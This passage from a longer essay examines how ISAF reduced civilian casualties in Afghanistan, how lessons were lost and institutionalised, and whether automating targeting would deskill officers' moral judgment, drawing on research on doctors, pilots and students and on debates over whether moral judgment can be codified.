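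The new guidance also left a loophole, because a commander could get air support under the self-defense rules by reporting "troops in contact" with the enemy. In September 2009, aircraft bombed two fuel trucks near Kunduz while people crowded around them to take fuel, killing about 30 civilians by the study's count. In October, ISAF narrowed the definition of "troops in contact" so that nobody could use it for a strike that was not self-defense.

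### The checkpoint again

By the first half of 2010, escalation of force was the largest source of civilian casualties caused by ISAF. The term refers to the sequence of signals, warnings and shots that soldiers use at checkpoints and around convoys. The directive was most specific about air strikes and gave soldiers little guidance on how to respond to an approaching car.

Sewall and colleagues examined 43 of these incidents from the first months of 2010. Only four began with a clear show of hostile intent, such as throwing rocks. In the other 39, the soldiers were still trying to find out whether there was a threat, and 34 of those incidents ended with a civilian dead or wounded. Units rarely reported drivers who saw the signal and stopped, so the sample understates how often warnings worked.

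ISAF's ban on warning shots by ground troops was meant as a correction but probably made matters worse. The command in southern Afghanistan came to believe that the ban had increased casualties by leaving soldiers with nothing to try between a signal and a lethal shot. Some airmen mistakenly thought the order applied to them too. Meanwhile, the Marine Corps sent out plastic shields and shin guards, which help in a riot but not against a car bomb.

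People who knew the area supplied better corrections. Canadian troops had brought in green lasers to stop cars and, at the last moment, asked some local Afghans about them. The Afghans were confused, because green means go. In Kandahar, a man who was arguing with his wife drove out of a side street straight at a convoy. A soldier saw that the driver was just distracted and shouted to the others to brace for impact, and they let the car hit them. On another occasion, soldiers signaled traffic to stop so they could cross a road. One vehicle kept coming, and they caused a civilian casualty when they could have let it pass before crossing.

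Afghan soldiers seem to have helped as well. Over four months, ISAF recorded 25 incidents with civilian casualties in operations with Afghan partners and 53 in operations without them, although 58 percent of operations had partners. The rate without partners was therefore higher by a factor of

(53 ÷ 25) × (58 ÷ 42) ≈ 2.9

ISAF troops said their Afghan partners could tell who belonged in a village and could explain behavior that baffled foreigners. But ISAF may have chosen easier missions for joint operations, and its database classed a convoy with a few Afghan soldiers at the back as partnered. The figure for partnered operations also comes from only three weeks of reports. The factor of three is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that local knowledge saved those lives.

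The team also found that the words used to describe people could imply that they were a threat before anyone had asked whether they were. Calling someone a "military-age male" suggests that he is a fighter, and troops routinely described anyone digging as planting a bomb.

### Whether civilian deaths led to attacks

Officers called their main reason for restraint "insurgent math". A strike that kills five insurgents but turns fifteen people against the coalition makes the war harder to win. Condra, Felter and colleagues used ISAF's records to test part of this idea in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010).

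Researchers compared Afghan districts whose violence had followed similar trends until coalition forces harmed civilians in one of them. A typical case of civilian harm led to about six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. Civilian deaths elsewhere in the country had no such effect. The researchers therefore attributed the rise to local people seeking revenge rather than to Taliban propaganda, which would also have increased violence in districts far from the deaths.

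Matching makes the comparison fairer but can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a unit that starts a new offensive may both harm more civilians and meet more resistance. The researchers also found no similar reaction in Iraq, so the result may not hold in other wars.

If civilian deaths don't provoke attacks in the next war, a rule based on insurgent math loses its strategic justification, though the moral reason for restraint remains. Sewall and colleagues call protecting civilians a matter of law and ethics as well as strategy, but they expect commanders to give it less weight in a major war against an equal opponent. Engineers who copied ISAF's rules into a machine would need to know the reason for each rule to tell when it should change.

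### Who brought the change about

Soldiers' experience alone does not explain these changes, since officers had the same experience of air strikes in 2006 as in 2009 and for years did little with it. Pressure also came from outside the military. Karzai felt that the Americans had ignored his protests, and even tried to silence them by bringing up corruption, until he threatened to restrict US operations. In late June 2009, The Washington Times (2009) reported, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon pointed to 800 civilian casualties in the first five months of the year. *Losing the People* (2009), a report by the advocacy group Campaign for Innocent Victims in Conflict (CIVIC), drew on interviews with 143 victims about the help they had received.

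The military's own analysts say its guidance "chased" incidents, usually those with many deaths or heavy press coverage. Journalists and the Afghan government put particular pressure on two groups of US special operations forces. One changed its methods, reduced civilian harm and stayed effective. The other did not adapt, and its superiors moved it toward training Afghan troops.

Outsiders also corrected the military's accounts. Early in his command, McChrystal defended his troops' accounts against Afghan allegations, later learned that the accounts were wrong, and had to apologize. UNAMA, the UN mission, investigated with the Afghan human rights commission, on site wherever possible. According to Every Casualty's *Casualty recording in Afghanistan*, UN and ISAF staff were eventually able to compare the results of their separate investigations. This gave ISAF an independent check on its own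 accounts.

Outside pressure largely explains when the rules changed, but much of their new content came from practitioners. Karzai demanded fewer deaths, but he lacked the expertise to show a Marine squad how to take a compound without a bomb. Four years of demands had achieved little before a commander decided to enforce them. The officers might have kept reissuing the same directive if nobody outside had disputed their reports.

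### What the troops said

Many soldiers disliked the directive, particularly those below the rank of captain. They worried that air support would come too late, or that an enemy they had let go would return and kill their friends. Some thought their commanders expected a war with no civilian deaths. One soldier said the military "makes us lions and feeds us raw meat" and then cages them in Afghanistan. Some Afghans sided with the troops. Units reported that villagers urged them to attack the Taliban and, when the coalition refused, concluded that it was not protecting them.

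Troops often blamed the directive for rules it did not contain. An ambush at Ganjgal on September 8, 2009, killed five Americans, and the men on the ground believed they had been denied air support because of the directive. The directive allowed air support in such a case, and investigators blamed a breakdown in communications at a higher headquarters. Some of the confusion arose because officers in the middle of the chain of command added their own restrictions to be safe. On August 1, 2010, Petraeus, who had replaced McChrystal, issued a new version of the directive that prohibited further restrictions without his approval.

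Petraeus's version also had a clearer rule, according to the extract released by CENTCOM, the US command for the region. The commander who approved a strike had to determine that no civilians were present. If he couldn't assess the risk, he could not strike, except under two conditions concerning the safety of ISAF and Afghan troops. RFE/RL expected the rule to please soldiers who wanted less ambiguity and annoy those who wanted to make their own split-second decisions. A programmer could write the rule into Arkin's governor in a few lines, but the governor would still need a way to detect whether civilians were present.

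It is hard to tell whether restraint led to more deaths among soldiers. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no apparent increase in friendly casualties and no loss of effectiveness. More coalition troops died in 2010 than in any other year of the war, but many more were deployed and the fighting was heavier. The soldiers' fear was reasonable in a single firefight, where a ten-minute delay can be fatal, and national totals can't show how often such delays killed soldiers.

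### Lessons that stayed where people learned them

American troops in Iraq had faced the checkpoint problem earlier and on a larger scale. In about six months of 2005, they reported 1,524 escalation-of-force incidents, in which 139 Iraqi civilians were killed and 488 injured. They changed their methods that year, and observers widely considered the changes successful. But the lessons did not seem to reach Afghanistan, where soldiers relearned many of them. ISAF's later lessons about air strikes did not reach the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011.

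Even inside Afghanistan, information about civilian casualties spread poorly. The Air Force asked fifty airmen what they knew about such incidents. Almost all had heard of Bala Balouk, but only four knew of any other air strike that had harmed civilians. The pilot, the ground commander and the soldiers who directed the Bala Balouk strike did not know the lessons analysts had drawn from it. Investigators' reports went to lawyers and the chain of command, who considered them too sensitive to share widely. A shared database held several thousand reports, mostly about single incidents, and no soldier could have read enough of them to see a pattern.

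Units also had no form for reporting the occasions when they had avoided harm, and usually did not report them. The analysts called these occasions "non-barking dogs". For example, a soldier might show exactly the judgment that commanders wanted by waiting, at some risk to himself, until he found that the man with the shovel was a farmer.

In 2011 ISAF expanded its tracking cell into a Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team, whose staff sent lessons back to the people training new units, according to *Recounting the Dead*. That November General John Allen issued another directive, which ISAF (2011) presented as putting his personal stamp on the campaign. But these arrangements covered only the war in Afghanistan. Lewis warned in 2013 that nobody in the US military was responsible for civilian harm issues as a whole, and recommended a permanent office.

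His research on drones gave another reason for one. He had found that in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, drone strikes were roughly ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. Common Dreams (2013) contrasted this result with President Obama's claim that conventional air power was less precise than drones. The result counts against the assumption that a camera and time to watch are enough to avoid civilian casualties, though it doesn't prove that remote crews judged worse, because the drones may have flown different missions.

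### From the Kabul strike to a permanent policy

On August 29, 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans, and US forces expected another attack. They had followed the car for about eight hours and mistaken the driver's errands for bomb preparations. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

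The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake a week after a New York Times investigation contradicted its account. The Air Force inspector general found no violation of the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias, errors in carrying out the strike and poor communication, and recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge their assumptions.

Lewis had identified this kind of mistake eight years earlier. He wrote that most civilian casualties in Afghanistan came from mistaking civilians for enemies, not from bombs that also hit bystanders, though the military had put far more effort into the second problem. As at the checkpoint near Karbala, a recent bombing had given people good reason to be more suspicious, and that suspicion made ordinary behavior look hostile.

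Congress had already required an independent review of the Pentagon's handling of civilian harm. RAND, a research institute, worked with CNA on the review, which covered how the department assessed, investigated, and responded to harm, and whether it had enough staff to do so. In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. CNA's *Civilian Harm Mitigation* lists the plan among the policies that CNA's advice informed. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was close to the permanent office that Lewis had asked for. It also put specialists in military commands and called for staff to test assumptions about targets before a strike.

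Defense Department Instruction 3000.17 turned the plan into standing policy in December 2023. ISAF's directives had lapsed when ISAF ended, but an instruction applies to the whole department until someone rescinds it. The policy also covers large wars. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) divides the work into four functions: building a picture of the civilian environment, mitigating harm, assessing it and responding to it.

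Whether these changes lasted depended on politics as well as written policy. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth was moving to close both the center and the policy office behind the plan. Congress had established the center by law in 2022, so officials could not lawfully abolish it on their own. They could still remove its staff, which would leave nobody to carry out the duties assigned in the instruction. In Afghanistan, soldiers had lost lessons because nobody had the job of keeping them. The army later gave people that job, but new leaders could decide they didn't want it done.

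### Which steps software could do

An automated force could carry out parts of this cycle better than ISAF did.

| Step | From data alone | With people who knew the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Record the incident | Every shot, position and image | Who the dead were |
| Investigate | What the machine detected and when | Why the driver did not stop |
| Find a pattern | Strikes on compounds kill more civilians | Why one unit has more incidents than another |
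| Change the rule | How many past strikes a new limit would have blocked | What troops can do instead, and at what risk |
| Retrain | The same update on every machine | Whether the rule suits another province |
| Measure the result | Casualties per operation | Deaths that no sensor recorded |

Software would most clearly have helped with finding the pattern. If units had recorded their strikes consistently, a simple program could have separated compounds from other targets years before analysts did. Analysts could also have used it to answer McChrystal's question about units. The study team did this by hand and found that one American brigade, Task Force Stryker, had a disproportionate number of incidents with vehicles. The team also knew that the brigade guarded roads, which explained at least part of the difference. A program without that information might have flagged the brigade as reckless.

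Software can also log the "non-barking dogs", the occasions when it held fire, as easily as it logs each shot, and engineers could use those cases to check whether waiting had been safe. They could also install a lesson on every machine the same night, whereas the pilot from Bala Balouk had not heard the lesson from his case a year later. Much of what the military forgot between Iraq and Afghanistan was the kind of information that software can store reliably.

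A fast correction helps only if it is right. The ban on warning shots seemed sensible at headquarters, but soldiers in the south noticed that it left them fewer ways to avoid killing someone. If ISAF had sent the ban to machines, they would all have applied it at once. The casualty count might have risen, but an engineer could have explained the increase in several ways, including more traffic and more fighting. Similarly, a database could have shown that drivers ignored the green laser, and the most likely conclusion from the data would have been that Afghans disregard warnings.

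McChrystal's directive poses a different problem. He changed his troops' behavior with almost the same words that had failed in 2008, by convincing people that he meant them. A machine running the 2008 text would not have changed its behavior, however often he raised the subject at briefings, until someone turned his concern into a different threshold or a new prohibition. His officers already knew how to fight without calling in an air strike, so they could work out what he wanted in situations he had not described.

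## What happens to judgment when it is no longer exercised

In writing about moral deskilling, Vallor worries that automated armies will eventually have only officers who have spent their whole careers approving a machine's proposals. Such an officer might not have known what to do with McChrystal's directive.

### Vallor's argument

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practicing them. A person becomes honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first following an honest person's example, and in time learns whom to tell, when, and how much. Vallor thinks soldiers learn restraint in the use of force the same way. They need moral skill, the practical knowledge of what to do, before they can have the virtue, but someone can have the skill and still act badly.

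Vallor then asks what people will have left to do if machines choose the targets. Supervising a machine takes a much narrower set of skills than making the decision, because a supervisor may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack and dozens of drones to watch. He can't investigate what is happening on the ground. She suspects he would have less discretion than an air traffic controller.

The person supervising the machine also has to be fit to overrule it. Vallor argues that he must first have made the same or similar decisions many times, learned from the results, and accepted correction from people who were already good at making them. In one of her examples, software detects an intrusion into a government network and asks a person to approve a counterattack. If the software works out every counterattack, nobody gets the practice needed to recognize a disproportionate one.

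An army might try to cultivate moral judgment in its software engineers instead of its soldiers, but the engineers would need somewhere to practice. Vallor thinks reading about just war theory would not be enough, and doubts that simulators have the "situational richness and moral gravity" to produce real virtue. People could not learn by imitating the machine either, because it reaches its decisions too differently from how they do.

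Much of this argument concerns how losing moral skill would affect soldiers. Vallor thinks the loss would matter even if machines harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Many people would be sorry if nobody could make beautiful things by hand any more, even if factories supplied all the same goods, and she thinks the loss of moral skill would matter far more.

Whether machines' specifications would get worse is a separate question. If machines went on deciding well for fifty years after the last experienced officer retired, that would show their specifications had not depended on him, but Vallor would still think the army had lost something valuable. People who see no value in military virtue for its own sake still need someone who can notice a bad rule. Vallor's point about the supervisor gives them a reason to worry, though she calls it an "empirical question" whether a given technology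 causes deskilling.

### When experience makes someone an expert

Practice matters only for skills that it can build. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts who judged well, agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The situation must offer cues that are reliably linked to what happens next, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander judging whether a building will collapse meets both conditions, but someone picking stocks does not, even if he feels confident.

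Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review that found real expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts and court judges. Recognizing a truck in drone video is a photo interpreter's task. Deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group is closer to an intelligence analyst's task, and deciding whether expected harm is excessive is closer to a judge's. A person can also be expert in only part of a job, like an auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud.

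They mention warfare, along with poker, as an uncertain environment in which good moves still reliably improve the odds. That is plausible for tactics, but the judgments behind a machine's rules for using force differ widely in how well soldiers can learn them:

| Judgment | Opportunity to practice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Is this driver attacking? | Many cars, but few that ignore the warnings | Quick, if soldiers can search the car |
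| Is this man planting a bomb? | Frequent on patrol | Quick, if soldiers go and look; often none after an air strike |
| How many civilians will this strike kill? | Rare for most officers | Late and incomplete |
| Is that number excessive? | Rare for most officers | Only other people's opinions |

The worry about lost practice is therefore most convincing for reading a situation and least convincing for judging proportionality. In the experiment by Statman and colleagues, officers with combat experience gave much the same answers as officers without it. If the ability to judge proportionality doesn't come from combat, taking people out of combat won't destroy it. Vallor could reply that officers also learn from colleagues' corrections, though those corrections may only pass on the habits of their own army.

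People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because his unwashed hands spread the disease. An army that counted every man it killed as a militant unless someone proved otherwise would similarly convince its officers that they were nearly always right.

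An army might lose little by letting human skill fade in some tasks. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals with formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Formulas have an advantage when cues are weak because they apply the cues consistently. But Kahneman and Klein agree that people must keep checking whether an algorithm still suits its environment, and that operators become less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions.

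### Doctors before and after AI

Some of the most direct evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through a patient's colon and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Researchers can measure a doctor's skill by how often he finds at least one adenoma in a colonoscopy without the software.

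Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. All had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. Adjusted for other differences, the odds of finding one were 0.69 times what they had been (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

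Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so something other than AI may explain the drop. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Overworked doctors may have missed more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the patients or the season could have made a difference.

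A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

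| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly after AI, but the trial can't rule out a sizable loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

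The timing of the tests may also explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. An army that kept its machines would be in the Polish doctors' position. Quick recovery of the skill would be somewhat reassuring, provided someone noticed that people needed to take over again and gave them time to relearn.

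Doctors in both countries also kept doing colonoscopies throughout. If AI caused the Polish decline, it probably changed how the doctors paid attention rather than what they knew. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the software reduced how far doctors' eyes traveled across the screen. An officer who makes no decisions of a certain kind for ten years loses much more practice than these doctors did.

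Vallor is mainly concerned with people who never acquire the skill, so the inexperienced doctors are more relevant. They did no worse after using AI than before, but their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first, and a comparison group that had learned without AI might have improved more in that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) did include such a comparison, though with only six doctors in total, and reported better results in later colonoscopies for those who had trained with AI.

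### Pilots and students

Spotting a polyp mostly requires looking, but flying an airliner also requires working out what is going on, and the two abilities may fade at different rates. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. If moral judgment fades in the same way, an officer might still carry out an attack competently after he has stopped noticing reasons not to make it.

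Students can also fail to learn something because a machine does it for them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, some of whom practiced math with a chatbot that gave answers. These students scored 48 percent higher in practice than students without a chatbot, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well on the exam as those who had never had one. The harm therefore depended on how much of the work the chatbot did for students, which supports Vallor's caution about predicting deskilling from automation alone.

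### What would count as evidence in soldiers

None of these experiments measured moral judgment. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, argues that deskilling has been documented in civilian work and that we should expect it in armies too. He believes early signs are visible in Gaza, where Israeli soldiers reportedly mocked the dead and recorded themselves destroying buildings, and where officers reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations in about 20 seconds.

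These reports don't show that anyone lost a skill. The soldiers who filmed demolitions were not necessarily those whose decisions the software had taken over, and the American troops who mistreated Iraqi civilians in 2006 did so without any targeting model. Güneysu also blames the imbalance between the two sides, the distance between soldiers and their targets, and permissive rules of engagement. He wants further research on how much of the dehumanization is due to AI. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may still know how to judge it properly but be under orders not to take the time.

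To show a loss of judgment, researchers would have to measure the same ability at least twice. They could give officers a set of cases to judge without a machine, introduce targeting software in some units before others, and repeat the test with new cases every year. Some cases should have answers that can be checked, such as whether a car in a real incident carried a bomb. For the others, researchers could record whether officers still noticed the facts that mattered, such as low sun at a checkpoint.

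To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 84 percent correct at the usual 5 percent significance level, the test would need about 490 judgments in each period, and more if each officer judged several cases. The Polish doctors made more than that in three months of ordinary work. Few officers face so many doubtful attacks in a career, so an army would have to rely mainly on written or simulated cases, which may not test how people judge under fire.

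### Whether soldiers learn morality in war

Sigurd Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, makes the most detailed objection to Vallor. In *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), Hovd argues that Vallor treats military virtue as something people can acquire only in war. The average soldier sees too little combat to develop a virtue from it, so he must bring most of his moral skill with him. Hovd adds that if only war taught people to judge war, elected civilians would have no basis for overseeing the military.

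Hovd illustrates this with Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. In March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in and around My Lai, Vietnam. Thompson landed his helicopter between the troops and fleeing villagers. Hovd traces Thompson's courage partly to his upbringing. Thompson had been a boy scout, was active in his church, and came from a Georgia family that denounced racism.

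Hovd also retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In Afghanistan in 2004, villagers sent a girl of about five or six to scout his sniper team for the Taliban while pretending to herd goats. According to Scharre, she was a lawful target, but nobody on the team even suggested shooting her.

These examples show that soldiers don't need combat experience to know they shouldn't massacre villagers or shoot a small child. But the snipers also had to realize that the girl was a spotter and that the team was in danger, and a decent civilian might have seen only a girl with goats. Hovd's objection applies well to recognizing what is wrong but less well to understanding a situation, which is also where experience produces the most expertise.

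Vallor's 2013 paper can partly accommodate Hovd's objection because it requires only experience of "the very same or a similar kind" of decision. Hovd attacks the stricter version in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), where Vallor writes that soldiers can't acquire military virtues in a classroom or even a simulator. She also writes there that technology could improve people's moral skills, although she thinks this potential is mostly unrealized.

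### Deskilled institutions

Hovd thinks an army can lose ethical skill even if its soldiers stay the same. In 1951 the NBA widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 to 12 feet, which reduced the advantage of very tall players such as George Mikan. Mikan was as good as before, but the game now rewarded different abilities. New weapons can similarly change which skills a commander needs.

Hovd is most concerned about the change in scale. An army can add autonomous weapons without finding an operator for each one, and drones have already made air power cheaper and less risky for the side that has them. The Obama administration defended its drone strikes by arguing that the technology itself was not unlawful and that the United States had long targeted enemy leaders from the air. Hovd replies that considering a drone by itself leaves out what it is like for civilians to live under drones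 all the time. Everyone who approves a strike might judge that strike well without anyone asking whether the whole campaign was justified. He therefore expects deskilling more among military leaders than among operators.

Hovd's account adds to the checks an army needs, because auditing attacks one at a time would miss the problem he describes. Vallor's concern still applies, since leaders also need information from people who can tell when a single attack goes wrong. Hovd bases his account on an interpretation of the drone campaign and doesn't measure how leaders' judgment changed.

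He also sees little ethical harm in moving knowledge that professionals once held as intuition into institutions and the design of machines. He thinks the danger is that the institution as a whole will lose that knowledge. On that view, a specification could preserve a veteran's judgment after the veteran retires, as long as someone could still tell when it no longer applied.

### Whether "deskilling" is the right word

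*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* (2023) accepts that the question matters but doubts that deskilling is the right concept for it. It also argues that the debate confuses warriors with soldiers and depends on a highly speculative idea of what autonomous weapons will be.

The concept of deskilling comes from Harry Braverman, who described in 1974 how factories broke skilled work into simple tasks. Hovd notes that Braverman was mainly concerned with power. Control of production passed from workers to managers and engineers, and the total knowledge in the factory could grow. If automation did the same to an army, the people who wrote specifications might know more than any officer had before. Vallor's question about where they would practice would still need an answer, but it would concern who holds the skill, not whether it had vanished.

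The words "warrior" and "soldier" suggest different kinds of practice. If a warrior's virtues come from personal combat, most members of a modern army never had the chance to develop them. A soldier may spend his career repairing trucks or planning supplies, so automating decisions to fire would take little moral practice away from him. The much smaller group of people who decide on attacks would lose that practice.

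Maven is already in wide use and can affect officers' practice even though it doesn't fire weapons, so the concern that officers' judgment will weaken without use is now only partly speculative. But nobody has yet observed an army in which a whole generation of officers left targeting to machines, so claims about that outcome are still predictions.

Another critic, Nigel Biggar, expects soldiers to become "differently skilled". Güneysu answers that a change to lesser skills is still deskilling. Both could be right, since the same officer might become much better at recognizing faulty sensor data and worse at distinguishing a farmer from a combatant.

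### Armies at peace

Most soldiers in peacetime never decide whether to kill anyone, yet armies remain able to fight by relying on exercises, military schools and the few people who served in the last war. If these can keep an army able to fight after twenty years of peace, they might also do so after twenty years of automation.

Armies, however, have a mixed record of retaining what they learn. Lessons from checkpoints in Iraq, for example, never reached Afghanistan. Armies seem better at keeping up drills and weapons skills than at remembering why drivers fail to stop, and civilians can be harmed while soldiers relearn it.

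Peace also differs from automation in two ways. First, a peacetime lieutenant rehearses the decision whether to fire because he may have to make it next year. If a machine will make it instead, his army has less reason to spend time and money training him for it. Second, when a war begins, soldiers in an army without machines quickly get practice, because they meet hundreds of drivers at checkpoints and find out which ones were dangerous. In an automated army, machines would screen the drivers, and the officers might finish the war with no more experience of judging them than they had at the start.

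## Whether practical wisdom can be stored

An army whose future officers will lack experience could try to store the judgment of those who have it. That judgment is close to what Aristotle called phronesis, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what a particular situation requires and to act on it.

"Storing" that capacity could mean three things. The army could keep past decisions, such as a file explaining why a sergeant held his gunner's fire as a white sedan approached. It could keep a disposition to decide similar cases alike, so that the next driver with the sun in his eyes is treated with the same patience. Or it could try to keep the ability to notice when a new case calls for a new rule, as the sergeant would have to do if bombers began to slow down and wave. Files can store the decisions, and a program can store the disposition for the kinds of cases its designers had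 in mind. Philosophers disagree mainly about whether the ability to notice can be stored.

### Why McDowell thinks rules run out

Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can be good at geometry but not practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particulars, which people learn through experience. He also says that laws must be general, even on matters where no general statement is right every time. He compares a ruling fitted to the facts to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

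The best-known modern version of this argument is McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell finds it implausible that anyone could write down an adult's moral outlook as a set of rules. However subtle the code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". He therefore rejects the view that a good person deduces what to do from a general rule and a fact, since that would work only if all the general rules could be written down. On that view, soldiers would reason that they should not shoot a driver who can't see their signals, that this driver can't see them, and so that they should not shoot him.

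One reason is that several considerations can bear on the same case. An action may upset one person while another has a right to it, and a kind person has to see which matters more in that case. McDowell denies that anyone can rank such concerns in advance for every situation. A good person instead sees one fact as the salient one and is guided by it. The sergeant knew that the car was fast and the sun was low, and he saw that the sun explained the driver's behavior.

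McDowell argues that a person can be consistent without following a rule, using an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both the rule his teacher meant and the odd one he followed. Repeating the instruction won't help if he understands it in his own way. McDowell concludes that even arithmetic depends on people sharing a sense of what counts as similar, so depending on it doesn't make moral judgment less rational.

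The example also applies to testing machines, because a machine can give a thousand correct answers and then a strange one on the next case. We trust other people to handle new cases as we would because they share our nature and upbringing. Engineers can't assume this about a machine, so they have to understand how it works or keep testing it.

### The argument against autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser used McDowell's claim against autonomous weapons in a 2015 paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out their argument like this:

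1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

To conclude that armies should not use such weapons, one also has to assume that whoever or whatever decides to kill in war must exercise moral judgment.

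Danaher disputes the first premise. A programmer who uses machine learning writes instructions for learning from examples and does not have to list moral principles. Purves and his colleagues rely partly on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce people's intuitive knowledge. Danaher distrusts claims about what AI can never do, because they tend to be disproven. Later developments support him, because trained models now handle ordinary language, which nobody managed to reduce to a complete set of rules.

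The second premise is more plausible for some weapons than for others. McDowell was writing about a whole conception of how to live, and a drone that hunts for people in a town needs much more of that than a system that only shoots down incoming rockets, which needs very little.

The added assumption is also doubtful. Purves and his colleagues accept that machines might make fewer factual mistakes than people and carry out decisions better, while still making moral mistakes. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks a morally inappropriate target 20 percent of the time because he is slow and misses things, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so only 5 percent of the time. Critics of Purves and his colleagues would use the machine. Purves and his colleagues reply that just war theory requires fighters to act for the right reasons. They consider this a strong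 objection to using the machine, but one that large enough benefits could outweigh.

If the figures were right, many people would choose the machine. But to calculate them, someone has to decide which of the machine's targets were morally inappropriate. An army therefore needs moral judgment more in the people who audit the machine than in the machine itself.

### Rules with exceptions

Moral generalists, who think principles matter in ethics, can accept that most rules have exceptions. The British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed in 1930 that a duty, such as keeping promises or not harming others, holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Medical ethicists later adopted a similar approach. When their principles proved too general to settle cases, many turned to "specification", or adding conditions to a principle until it settles the case.

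*Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* traces this history and defends the view that no one can fully state how moral properties depend on ordinary facts. *Can Morality Be Codified?* examines four types of theory that claim to codify morality and argues that none succeeds.

A generalist can answer McDowell by questioning his idea of a virtue. McDowell assumes that genuine kindness never leads to a wrong act, so a kind person must be sensitive to everything else that might matter, and nobody could write all that down. If kindness instead provides one reason among others, it is much easier to describe. How to weigh those reasons is still hard to describe, and applying the word "excessive" in the rule of proportionality requires weighing them.

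ISAF used something like specification when it narrowed the definition of "troops in contact", but its officers first had to notice the loophole in the old definition. Defenders of rules often concede that this kind of skill is necessary. Brad Hooker, for example, who argues that acts are right if the best set of rules allows them, grants that it can take imagination and judgment to tell whether a rule applies.

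MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, is more optimistic about rules and defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce the law. He stresses that law and morality are structured much like an automaton. His view is a useful corrective, because a soldier who departs from a rule that strikes him as wrong may be perceptive, but he may also be frightened or vengeful. An army might reasonably give up some good exceptions to prevent a larger number of bad ones.

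### Precedents

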